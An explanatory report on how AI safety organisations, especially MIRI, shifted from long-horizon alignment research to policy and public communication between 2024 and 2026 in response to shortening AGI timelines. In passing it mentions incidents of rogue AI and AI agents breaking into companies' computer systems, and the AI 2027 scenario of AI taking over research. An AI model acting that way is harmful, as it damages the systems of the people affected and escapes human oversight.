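# How AI safety organisations changed course when they expected less time, 2024 to 2026

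## What short timelines are and why they change an organisation's plans

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so people in the field have always had to guess when those systems would arrive. Between 2024 and 2026, several AI safety organisations dropped, shrank or redirected long-running work, and said one reason was that very powerful AI might be only years away. These changes are pivots, meaning deliberate moves of staff, money or effort from one kind of work to another.

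The organisations in this report are of several kinds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, worked for most of its history on the theory of alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do a lot of good. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds other people's work. Safeguarded AI is a British government research programme. Google DeepMind, Google's AI company, has a team for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. The training programmes spend weeks or months trying to turn newcomers into researchers. Several of these organisations grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it.

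### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but organisations define it differently. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) required a system to be on the market, to cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of that job's useful non-physical tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a small group of forecasters, uses AGI to mean an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses it to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon':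 AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. Coefficient Giving prefers the term transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, which leaves open what abilities the AI would need.

A timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. It is best given as a spread of probabilities, because a single year hides most of what the forecaster believes. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel names 2050, but also gives a one in four chance that AGI comes by 2039 and a one in four chance that it comes after 2065. These forecasts assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. In Forethought's *Broad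 Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the evidence cannot pin the date down and that sensible plans have to allow for a wide range of dates.

Short timelines are the view that AGI is likely, or likely enough to plan for, within about ten years or less. The words "likely enough" carry a lot of weight here, since a person who puts one chance in four on the next decade may quite reasonably plan around it. The label has also drifted. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, ten to twenty years counted as short. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that even long-time sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun had come down to about ten years. (Rob Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, so he works for one of the organisations that pivoted.)

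The payoff horizon of a piece of work is the time between starting it and its first useful effect. Suppose three engineers build a test of whether a chatbot will help a stranger break into a hospital's computers. They need some months to write the tasks and a few more to try them on current models, and within a year a company can use the results when deciding whether to release its next model. Now suppose three mathematicians want to define exactly what it means for a machine to have a goal, and to work out when that goal would survive the machine rewriting its own code. They might take five years to find consistent definitions, five more to learn whether the definitions fit any system people actually build, and another five before an engineer can use them. The figures are invented and research rarely keeps to a schedule, but the difference in scale is real. Work with a payoff horizon of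 about ten years or more is long-horizon work. The mathematicians' project belongs to a branch of it called agent foundations, which MIRI pursued for years. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on goals, beliefs and decisions, meant as groundwork for alignment.

### Why a nearer date counts against slow work

If AGI arrives in 2032, a fifteen-year project that began in 2026 gives its first useful result nine years late. By then the harm it was meant to prevent will have happened or been avoided for other reasons, and AI systems may be able to finish the research themselves in far less time. The engineers' test would have been in use for five years by 2032. Even for a planner who is unsure of that date, moving probability from the 2050s to the early 2030s lowers the expected value of the slow project and leaves that of the quick one unchanged. Since the same people and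 money could go to either, a planner who shortens their timeline will tend to shift both towards quick work.

Short timelines affect different kinds of organisation in different ways. They influence which problems a research institute chooses to work on. A careers adviser has to consider that a student who takes the advice to do a doctorate may not begin independent work for six years. A funder can let its existing grants finish and then not renew them. A training programme has to ask how long after graduation its students become useful.

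The research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* begins with the point that different strategies make sense for short and long timelines, but the best mix is unsettled, and whether slow work still has the greater expected value is disputed. In his interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord agrees that work aimed at an early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it bears on the period when society is least prepared. But by Wiblin's summary, he rejects blanket advice to take on only projects that produce results soon, even though he thinks transformative AI is probably about a decade away.

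### How expectations moved from late 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It announced a stronger one, o3, that December. Many people in the industry then expected AGI sooner. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, spoke of two to three years. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, and Wiblin thinks its very large audience also shifted the mood. At the start of 2025 users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI in July 2031.

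Individual forecasts moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the medians of two of its members, the dates by which each saw an even chance of AGI. Eli Lifland moved his from 2035 to 2031 between mid-2024 and April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and the better known of the two, moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, while short timelines were spreading. Both then moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

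| Forecaster | Early 2025 | Turn of 2025–26 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo (median) | 2028 | December 2030 | about mid-2029 (April) |
| Eli Lifland (median) | 2031 | January 2035 | about mid-2033 (April) |
| Demis Hassabis (range) | in three to five years | in five to ten years | in two to three years (October) |

The April figures for Kokotajlo and Lifland come from subtracting a year and a half, which is how far their medians had moved according to the AI Futures Project. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives Hassabis's latest estimate and the one before it. His row needs some caution because other outlets give different earlier figures for him, as the Free Press Journal notes.

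Wiblin gives several reasons why forecast dates moved later in the second half of 2025. AI companies had trained the reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, mainly mathematics and code, and the skill mostly did not carry over to messier work, as many people had hoped it would. The models got much better at proofs but no better at booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from letting the models think for longer, which nobody could scale up much further without far more computer chips. Ord estimated that training on checkable problems might be a millionth as efficient, per unit of computing, as the older method of learning to predict text. The models also still did not learn on the job as a new employee does. By January 2026 the Metaculus date had moved out to November 2033.

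Opinion had already begun to turn by then. In December 2025 tens of thousands of programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out sizeable software projects largely alone. METR, a research organisation, found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete half the time was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before mid-2024. In July, Wiblin (2026) revisited the question in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and withdrew part of his earlier argument about cost. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that the cost of having AI do METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of the cost of a human doing them, even as the tasks grew. He put his own shift at about one year. In January he had thought fully automated AI research plausible from 2029 or 2030, and he now thought it plausible in 2028. He also quoted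 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher in US government service writing in a personal capacity, who called timelines of one to four years "consistent with existing trends". Christiano's statement is weaker than a prediction, though people may easily hear it as one.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast dates only slightly earlier than in April. They also clarified that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention, so an organisation that thinks regulation will slow development should expect later dates.

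The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 found later median dates, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The expert median is about twenty years later than Kokotajlo's mid-2029. Definitions explain some of the gap, because the survey's definition requires a product on sale at a tolerable price and agreement among the panel, and both could lag behind the invention. Definitions are unlikely to explain most of it, because the AI Futures Project sets a higher standard of ability, the level of the top experts. The two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

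The panel's recent record gives some reason to discount its date. Its experts and superforecasters were asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and their median answers were about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, with AI experts somewhat closer. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had argued in 2025 for taking AGI by 2030 seriously, so the finding favours his own view, but the numbers are easy to check. He also concedes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output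 by now, and a forecast about every desk job in the economy may depend more on those effects than on test scores.

Wiblin's evidence for the slower forecast comes from messy work. A shop in San Francisco with an AI manager opened with $94,000 in the bank and had $64,000 about three months later, with most of the difference spent on rent. Wiblin thinks four open questions mainly divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from people who expect it in fifteen to twenty-five years. They are how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on tasks like running that shop, how many human skills an AI needs before it can improve itself unaided, whether current training methods leave out something essential, and whether a shortage of computing power would hold back automated researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that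 every group has shortened its estimate in recent years and that none is especially reliable.

The swings matter less for planning than the headlines suggested. Moving the Metaculus date from 2031 to 2033 changes nothing for a one-year project begun in 2025, or for a fifteen-year project, which would finish too late on either date. It matters a good deal for work that takes six or seven years. Wiblin also argues that the AI industry has grown by drawing chips, electricity and engineers away from other uses, and that by about 2032 there will be little left to draw, so progress will probably slow if AGI has not come by then. In that case the fifteen-year project may finish in time. A planner who takes this seriously would want some work ready by 2030 and some ready much later, and would worry most about having only the first kind.

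### Three checks on a pivot

An organisation can say it changed course because of short timelines when they were only a small part of the reason, or no part of it. Three checks help to judge how much timelines mattered.

It matters whether the organisation itself named time as a reason, in its own words and near the date of the change. Outsiders often supply a motive afterwards, and they can easily assume that anyone in this field thinks AGI is close. It also matters whether the organisation gave a number of years. MIRI polled its staff about AGI dates, but some organisations say only that things are moving quickly, which commits them to much less.

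The next thing to look at is what the organisation stopped doing. New priorities are easy to announce, and a growing organisation can add a programme without giving anything up. Closing a team, ending a grant stream or no longer publishing on a subject does mean giving something up, and these decisions provide specific cases for the argument about lost long-horizon work.

The last check, what else had changed at the time, is the hardest to carry out from outside. Researchers may have been disappointed by their old work, a new donor may have appeared, or politicians may suddenly have become willing to listen. Any of these could lead to the same pivot even if AGI were forty years away. The trend in forecasts gives some evidence. An organisation that cited the nearness of AGI in early 2025 was following the trend, while one that did so that autumn was going against it and presumably had its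 own reasons. This evidence is limited because boards take months to make decisions and change budgets, so an organisation may have made its decision before the trend changed and announced it afterwards.

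## MIRI's move from alignment research to public communication and policy

MIRI announced its change of course in January 2024, a year before the run of short forecasts in early 2025, so those forecasts did not prompt it. Its researchers already expected AGI fairly soon. Its leaders had also lost faith in their main research programme more than three years before the announcement, which is part of the explanation for the pivot.

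Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that a greater intelligence would be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people worried about the risks of AI. It began research on agent foundations in 2013, and in 2017 it shifted its main effort to new alignment projects that involved far more engineering.

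In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's chief executive, wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He had no replacement ready and said MIRI was regrouping and looking for plans that might still work. In the passage that MIRI later reprinted, he did not mention when AGI might arrive.

The search lasted through 2021 and 2022. MIRI kept its agent foundations work and its 2017 projects going on a small scale, and its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. Its staff talked with other people working on AI risk and wrote down why they thought the situation was so bad. They thought researchers understood far too little about how to align a system smarter than themselves, and that most of the field was not working on the hard part. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote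 that he could see no way out "through hard work alone".

### The update of January 2024

Malo Bourgon, whom MIRI had named chief executive the previous October, set out the new plan in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI's first priority would be policy work to raise the chance that major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of the wrong hands. Communications came second, and Bourgon described it as a means to the policy aim. He expected research to rank below both, though MIRI would still support some alignment research and research that served the other two objectives. The shift had happened during 2023, but in his *Written statement* (2023) to four US senators that November, Bourgon still introduced MIRI as an institute that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

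Until 2023, MIRI put more hope in a technical solution than in an enforceable worldwide halt, because the obstacles to a halt are so obvious. Bourgon said MIRI changed its view because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful about public opinion and governments. Harlan Stewart, who revived MIRI's newsletter in April 2024, described the change the same way.

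The new hope came from events in 2023. In March *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide stop to large training runs. It was the magazine's most viewed web page for a week and led to a question at a White House press briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, warned the public about AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Late that year Bourgon attended a Senate forum, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking each guest for their "p(doom)", or probability of doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

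The update discusses AGI timelines mainly in a footnote. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, using the definition of AGI from a Metaculus question. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, raised considerably by one answer of 52 years. The majority said fewer than ten. The median points to about 2032, close to the Metaculus forecast in January 2026. Bourgon used "soon" more loosely, to mean that AGI might well be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to be thirty or more. In *The Problem* (2024), a standing statement of its position, MIRI declined to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if that were still two decades away.

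### How far time caused the move

MIRI passes the first check on a pivot because it named time as a reason and gave a number of years. That estimate had not changed much, however. Bourgon wrote that MIRI already had short timelines before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and those staff now thought it more plausible that AGI would need few or no new algorithms. He called this a "further pessimistic update for some of us".

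MIRI's estimate of the time left before AGI had shrunk a little, but its leaders' estimate of the time alignment research would need seems to have grown much more. A commenter under the update quoted a tweet in which Yudkowsky said he no longer believed that civilisation as it stands would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. He thought people would have to become more intelligent first. Bourgon reported that Yudkowsky and Soares both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its present level of ability. On their view, the research programme would not have succeeded even with 27 years, three times the poll's median.

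Others at MIRI gave more weight to how soon AGI might arrive. Bourgon said that alignment research would probably not have time to produce results unless policy gave the field more time. In the comments on the update, a staff member wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that alignment will not be solved in time. People who think this way would presumably go back to research if they came to believe that AGI was fifty years away.

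MIRI's expectation that time was short influenced its decision, but it had held that expectation for years. It gave up its main research programme in 2020 because its leaders no longer believed in it, and it turned to policy in 2023 because the public and politicians had begun to listen. The expectation of little time helps to explain why MIRI chose to demand a halt instead of starting another ten-year research programme. New money played no part. MIRI was living on gifts from 2020 and 2021, and at the end of 2024 it still did not know how many of its old funders would pay for the new strategy.

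### Thiergart's dissent and the technical governance team

Bourgon published the plan with a disagreement from Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to a push for regulation in the short term, but wrote that research was its greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on it and hire more people for experimental work.

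She wanted a different kind of research, meaning technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and thought MIRI's experience in agent foundations could supply theoretical frameworks for it. Her intended readers were government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected more from influencing those companies, and from a scientific consensus about the risks, than from regulation in the next one to three years. She thought there was less need for philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Her dissent is therefore only partly a defence of long-horizon work, since she wanted someone to work out within a year or two how to regulate AI by measurement.

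In April 2024 MIRI announced a technical governance team, at first just Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and planned to expand it to between five and eight people by the end of the year. Their job was to design the technical side of rules that would still work as AI approached and passed human ability. They looked for weaknesses in responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. They also answered requests for comment from US, EU and UN bodies.

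Much of the team's later work is about whether a halt could be verified. Training the most advanced models takes very many specialised chips, so an inspector who knew where the chips were and how they were being used could, in principle, tell whether a country was complying. The team's 2024 papers covered ways to verify an international agreement on AI and the limits of testing models for dangerous abilities. In late 2025 the team compared four ways governments might respond to AI that is about to surpass people, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. MIRI already held this view, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it would be from a group with no prior position.

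### The communications strategy of May 2024

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, explained the public side of the pivot in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. Under its first heading, "The Objective: Shut it Down", she wrote that MIRI would try to convince the major powers to stop the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, worldwide.

She expected most laws meant to keep humanity alive to end as weak compromises, because legislators make concessions to form coalitions. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they came to believe that building misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI would therefore tell them this bluntly. Meanwhile, it would also ask governments and AI companies for something smaller, an "off-switch". By this she meant controls on computing power and agreed procedures, set up in advance,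 that would let them stop dangerous development later if they decided to.

MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Duleba also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with a background in national security. She included the general public because elected politicians want to please voters, and technical readers because they are the ones who can find mistakes in MIRI's arguments. She did not expect to persuade most recognised AI experts and did not think it necessary.

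She planned to begin with durable material, such as a new website and a short book, that people could turn to after hearing a MIRI spokesperson on a podcast or the news. The communications team would not organise protests or produce demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. She thought the abilities that worried MIRI most could not be demonstrated until it was too late. The team also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because the institute was already short of his time and energy.

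### Small output, then a bestseller

MIRI's communications team published little in its first year. According to Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the team began 2024 with two people, hired three more by the end of April and then missed its launch dates for the website. Web developers and changes of plan caused some of the delay, but the biggest difficulty was explaining technical and upsetting ideas to people with less technical knowledge than MIRI's usual readers. The staff also disagreed over what would convince these readers. Long-serving staff knew the many ways clever people misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, and people in each group often doubted the other's methods. By spring, Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything.

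When MIRI posted its status report at the end of 2024, a reader counted two governance papers and four media appearances by Yudkowsky among the links. A member of the communications team replied that the list was incomplete but that public output had been "quite small". Howe admitted that some staff were disappointed too, but said MIRI had meant 2024 to be a year of hiring and preparation.

The work they were preparing included a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which appeared in September 2025. It argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would kill everybody on Earth. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general endorsed it, and MIRI (2025) reported that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had drawn millions of views.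 Some journalists called the book essential and others dismissed it. It has cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it has earned.

A draft treaty went up on the book's website when the book launched, and MIRI's technical governance team expanded it into a full draft agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to stop dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using current, safe applications. A sympathetic government could use the draft as a starting point. It is still a proposal by researchers at a charity, and MIRI said in late 2025 that its team was only beginning to turn such high-level plans into steps that a legislature could take.

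### Money

| Year | MIRI's spending | Main effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | alignment research, with the largest team |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | regrouping |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | hiring for communications and governance |
| 2025 | about $7.1 million | the book and the draft agreement |
| 2026 | about $8 million (budgeted) | a larger communications team |

By 2025, MIRI was spending nearly as much on communication and policy as it had spent on alignment research at the height of that work. Its 2026 budget set aside $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, and most of what it now counts as research is governance work. MIRI says it still supports a small amount of alignment research by its own staff.

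In December 2025 MIRI (2025) told newsletter readers that it had money for 15 months. It wanted 24, and ran its first fundraiser in six years with a target of $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 individual donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's survival, matched $1.6 million of it. The total of $3.4 million was 57% of the target, but the most MIRI had ever raised in this way. Returning donors supplied 62% of the individual gifts, so a fair number of the people who had paid for alignment research were also willing to pay for public campaigning.

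An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraising target, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, gave $10 million. MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled. Without these two gifts, the fundraiser had suggested that the new strategy had some support, but not a lot. Moskovitz's gift was about three times what it had raised.

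### Attention and policy in 2026

MIRI used the money to grow quickly. Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger (2026) reported in March, in *MIRI Newsletter #125*, that the communications team had grown from 5 people to 13. By the end of June it was running AI StopWatch, a news and commentary service that publishes seven days a week and also covers jobs, robots and privacy. In *Announcing* (2026), MIRI acknowledged that the range might surprise long-time readers, but said that people who come for those subjects may then be more willing to listen about extinction. This is a softer approach than the one Duleba described in 2024. MIRI also advertised a protest march in San Francisco and asked its supporters to urge their representatives to back an international halt.

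MIRI continued this work at a faster pace in the second half of 2026. Its technical governance team had six papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. On 16 September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* and offered 1,000 free electronic copies. MIRI then published a statement on the danger from AI by Aaron Scher of the governance team, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on the institute's behalf. Its next post, *Meeting the moment*, was prompted by the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, calls for a slowdown from AI executives and over a thousand employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. In October, MIRI updated a memo on the Chinese government's statements in favour of international rules for AI. In an interview that month, reported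 in IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026), Soares put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50% and said he does not save for retirement.

MIRI has won attention in Congress. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book there in January 2026, and several members had told MIRI that it had a valuable effect on their thinking. In late 2025 MIRI said it "remains to be seen" how far this would lead to action.

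A year later some of its aims had reached Congress as bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on superintelligence at a Washington meeting in September (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026), and each has introduced a version of the same bill. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, explains that it would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal safety review is running, and would ban superintelligence outright. The ban is close to what MIRI wants, but the pause is temporary and covers only the United States, whereas MIRI wants an indefinite worldwide halt. In November both bills were still in committee.

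It is hard to say how much of this is due to MIRI. The Future of Life Institute organised the September meeting, and Sanders had held his own forum on the threat from AI in April. AI agents had also broken into companies' computer systems during the summer, which would have alarmed legislators even without MIRI. The attention has not removed the ordinary obstacles to passing a law. President Trump opposes binding regulation of AI, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections.

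### Whether MIRI is the right group for politics

Some supporters of the pivot doubted that MIRI could carry it out. One, who had hoped for the change for a while, commented on the EA Forum's copy of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI had probably recruited its staff for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, and that outreach takes different skills. Events over the next two years partly supported his concern. MIRI hired writers, but in late 2025 Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers still did most of the talking to policymakers, and MIRI was still advertising for people with policy experience. Its charitable status also limits its political campaigning.

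Other advisers thought MIRI was too blunt and told Duleba to stay within the range of respectable opinion and save up credibility for when it counted. She answered that many organisations already do this, and that many of their employees agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public. She also thought that audiences notice manipulation, and that only the full message could move a government to take such drastic action. She accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI, and that its staff were new to politics and were probably making mistakes. Howe, in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, went further and described MIRI's writers as "barely in the persuasion business", since they set out the facts and expect the conclusion to seem as logical to readers as it does to them. This sounds too simple, given how long the same writers had argued over what readers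 find convincing.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, share much of MIRI's alarm but reject its tone and its main demand. In their October 2026 interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty between the United States and China a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deadly AI accident to push the two presidents into an emergency deal, and he said that nobody yet has the technology to check with confidence that China is complying. He also disagreed with Yudkowsky about what to say in public. If the Harrises are right, Duleba's campaign is seeking the wrong kind of agreement, but the governance team's work on verification becomes more useful, because any deal would need it.

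One commenter on the January update feared that if MIRI staked everything on the claim that alignment is very hard, and researchers then made progress, or seemed to, nobody would listen to its other warnings. The same person quoted a reply to Yudkowsky's tweet, which argued that if policymakers cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work, they cannot tell that MIRI is right either. MIRI's staff answered that its spokespeople make other arguments too, and that they lead with this one because they believe it and because their own support for a halt depends on it. One reader added that if MIRI turned out to be wrong, people ought to trust it less. That is an honest position, but it doesn't help a senator who hears one expert call alignment hopeless and another call it manageable, and who has no good way to choose between them. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, even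 sympathetic readers argued over whether Yudkowsky's theory had made predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe.

### Whether MIRI's pessimism discourages research

The longest criticism in the comments on the January update came from someone who thought foundational research might still succeed. The commenter estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence about what others might do. Physicists of the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they believed carried light, because they could not let go of the idea of absolute rest. Once Einstein abandoned that idea, the problem was quickly solved. The commenter argued that MIRI might be making the same mistake with its own concepts. They wanted more people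 to try unfamiliar starting points, and feared that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would discourage them.

The critic did not dispute MIRI's dates, but thought a solution was possible within ten years, perhaps much sooner. Ten years is about as long as MIRI's median researcher expected to have. The two sides disagree about how long the work would take, and neither has much evidence, because nobody knows how far a field is from an idea it has not had. The ether is also a selected example, since many problems that clever people have worked on have stayed unsolved for a century.

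A reply to the criticism praised it and agreed with most of it. Bourgon's update partly answers it too, saying that giving up would be a mistake and that a breakthrough, if one came, would probably come from an unexpected direction. People would be better placed to use it, he wrote, if they had not talked themselves into optimism first. But the update also reports the view of Yudkowsky and Soares that people as they are now should not be attempting alignment, and a young mathematician who took that advice would do something else. Whether many have done so is unknown. The more direct loss was at MIRI itself, which closed its agent foundations team later in 2024.

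## The closing of MIRI's agent foundations team

The closing of the agent foundations team is the clearest case of MIRI giving up long-horizon work. Soares and Yudkowsky set up the team, whose members included Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. MIRI kept it at the same size through its years of regrouping. The whole team left at the end of June 2024, about six months after MIRI announced that policy would come first.

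### A reasoner inside its own world

Textbook decision theories usually treat the person deciding as separate from the thing they are deciding about, as a chess player is separate from the board. But an AI runs on computers that are part of the world it makes predictions about, its predictions change what people do, and it may be able to rewrite its own code. Researchers in agent foundations ask how something in that position should reason.

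Suppose a machine must announce the probability, from 0 to 1, that a lamp will be on at noon. An engineer has wired the lamp to come on exactly when the announced number is below one half. If the machine announces 0.3, the lamp comes on, so the right answer was 1. If it announces 0.7, the lamp stays off, so the right answer was 0. Any number the machine announces will be wrong, however capable the machine is. A person who reads the number first can predict with certainty whether the lamp will be on.

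The machine can avoid this problem if it can toss a coin internally and announce 0.499 on heads and 0.501 on tails. The lamp then comes on half the time, and both announcements are within a thousandth of that frequency. But the machine must not have access to the result of the toss. If it did, it could work out whether the lamp was about to come on, and its announcement would be wrong again. Agent foundations researchers look for repairs like this that work in general, and for decisions as well as forecasts, since a machine that can predict its own choice also has trouble working out what would happen if it chose differently.

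In his main project, which he calls tiling agents, Demski studies when an agent that can modify itself will keep certain properties, such as the ones that make it safe. Suppose a program acts only when it can prove that the action is harmless, and it is deciding whether to write a faster successor with the same rule. It must first prove that whatever the successor proves harmless really is harmless. If both use the same rules of proof, the program has to prove that its own proofs are reliable. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system can prove it. Otherwise it could prove every statement, including the false ones. So the program has to refuse the upgrade, weaken the successor's rules, or accept something less than proof.

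In reply to a reader, Demski said that the difficulty is in trust rather than copying. An agent has to trust something at least as intelligent as itself, which it cannot predict in detail and can judge only on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals. People face the same problem with AI, and he hopes that results about tiling would also show when they can justifiably trust it.

### Two accounts of the departure

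In late June, MIRI told its newsletter readers that the team would be "parting ways" with the institute and that its members would continue as independent researchers. AI had advanced rapidly, and Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity handles the legal and financial side for a group that raises its own money. They decided against both. The announcement warmly praised the team's work but did not explain that decision.

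This relied more directly on a lack of time than the January update, in which Bourgon had also cited the new political opening. It did not give a number of years.

Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* on 8 August that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its pivot, and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Arguing over the decision, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had found no funding, but he meant to carry on with roughly the same research, as people inside and outside MIRI had advised.

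The two accounts agree on the facts, but "parting ways" suggests that both sides chose the separation, and "independent researcher" in Demski's case meant a researcher without a salary. MIRI had enough money to keep a small team of theorists, but it would have had to hire fewer of the communications and governance staff it now wanted more. MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years and so just above its usual minimum. It also expected its spending to rise to between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025 as it hired those staff.

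Demski also complained that his time at MIRI had left him burned out on highly secretive work. There had always been an idea that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but he never knew what. He thought secrecy had slowed the research significantly by cutting researchers off from criticism, and he planned to work more openly. He did not say how much of the team's own work had been secret. If much of it was, the team's record is weaker evidence of whether outsiders could make progress on the same questions.

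### The people and the work, 2024 to 2026

Demski asked readers to support him through Patreon, a site for regular donations. His top tier was $50 at first, and one reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to make a salary. Others told him to ask for more, and someone promptly signed up at $500.

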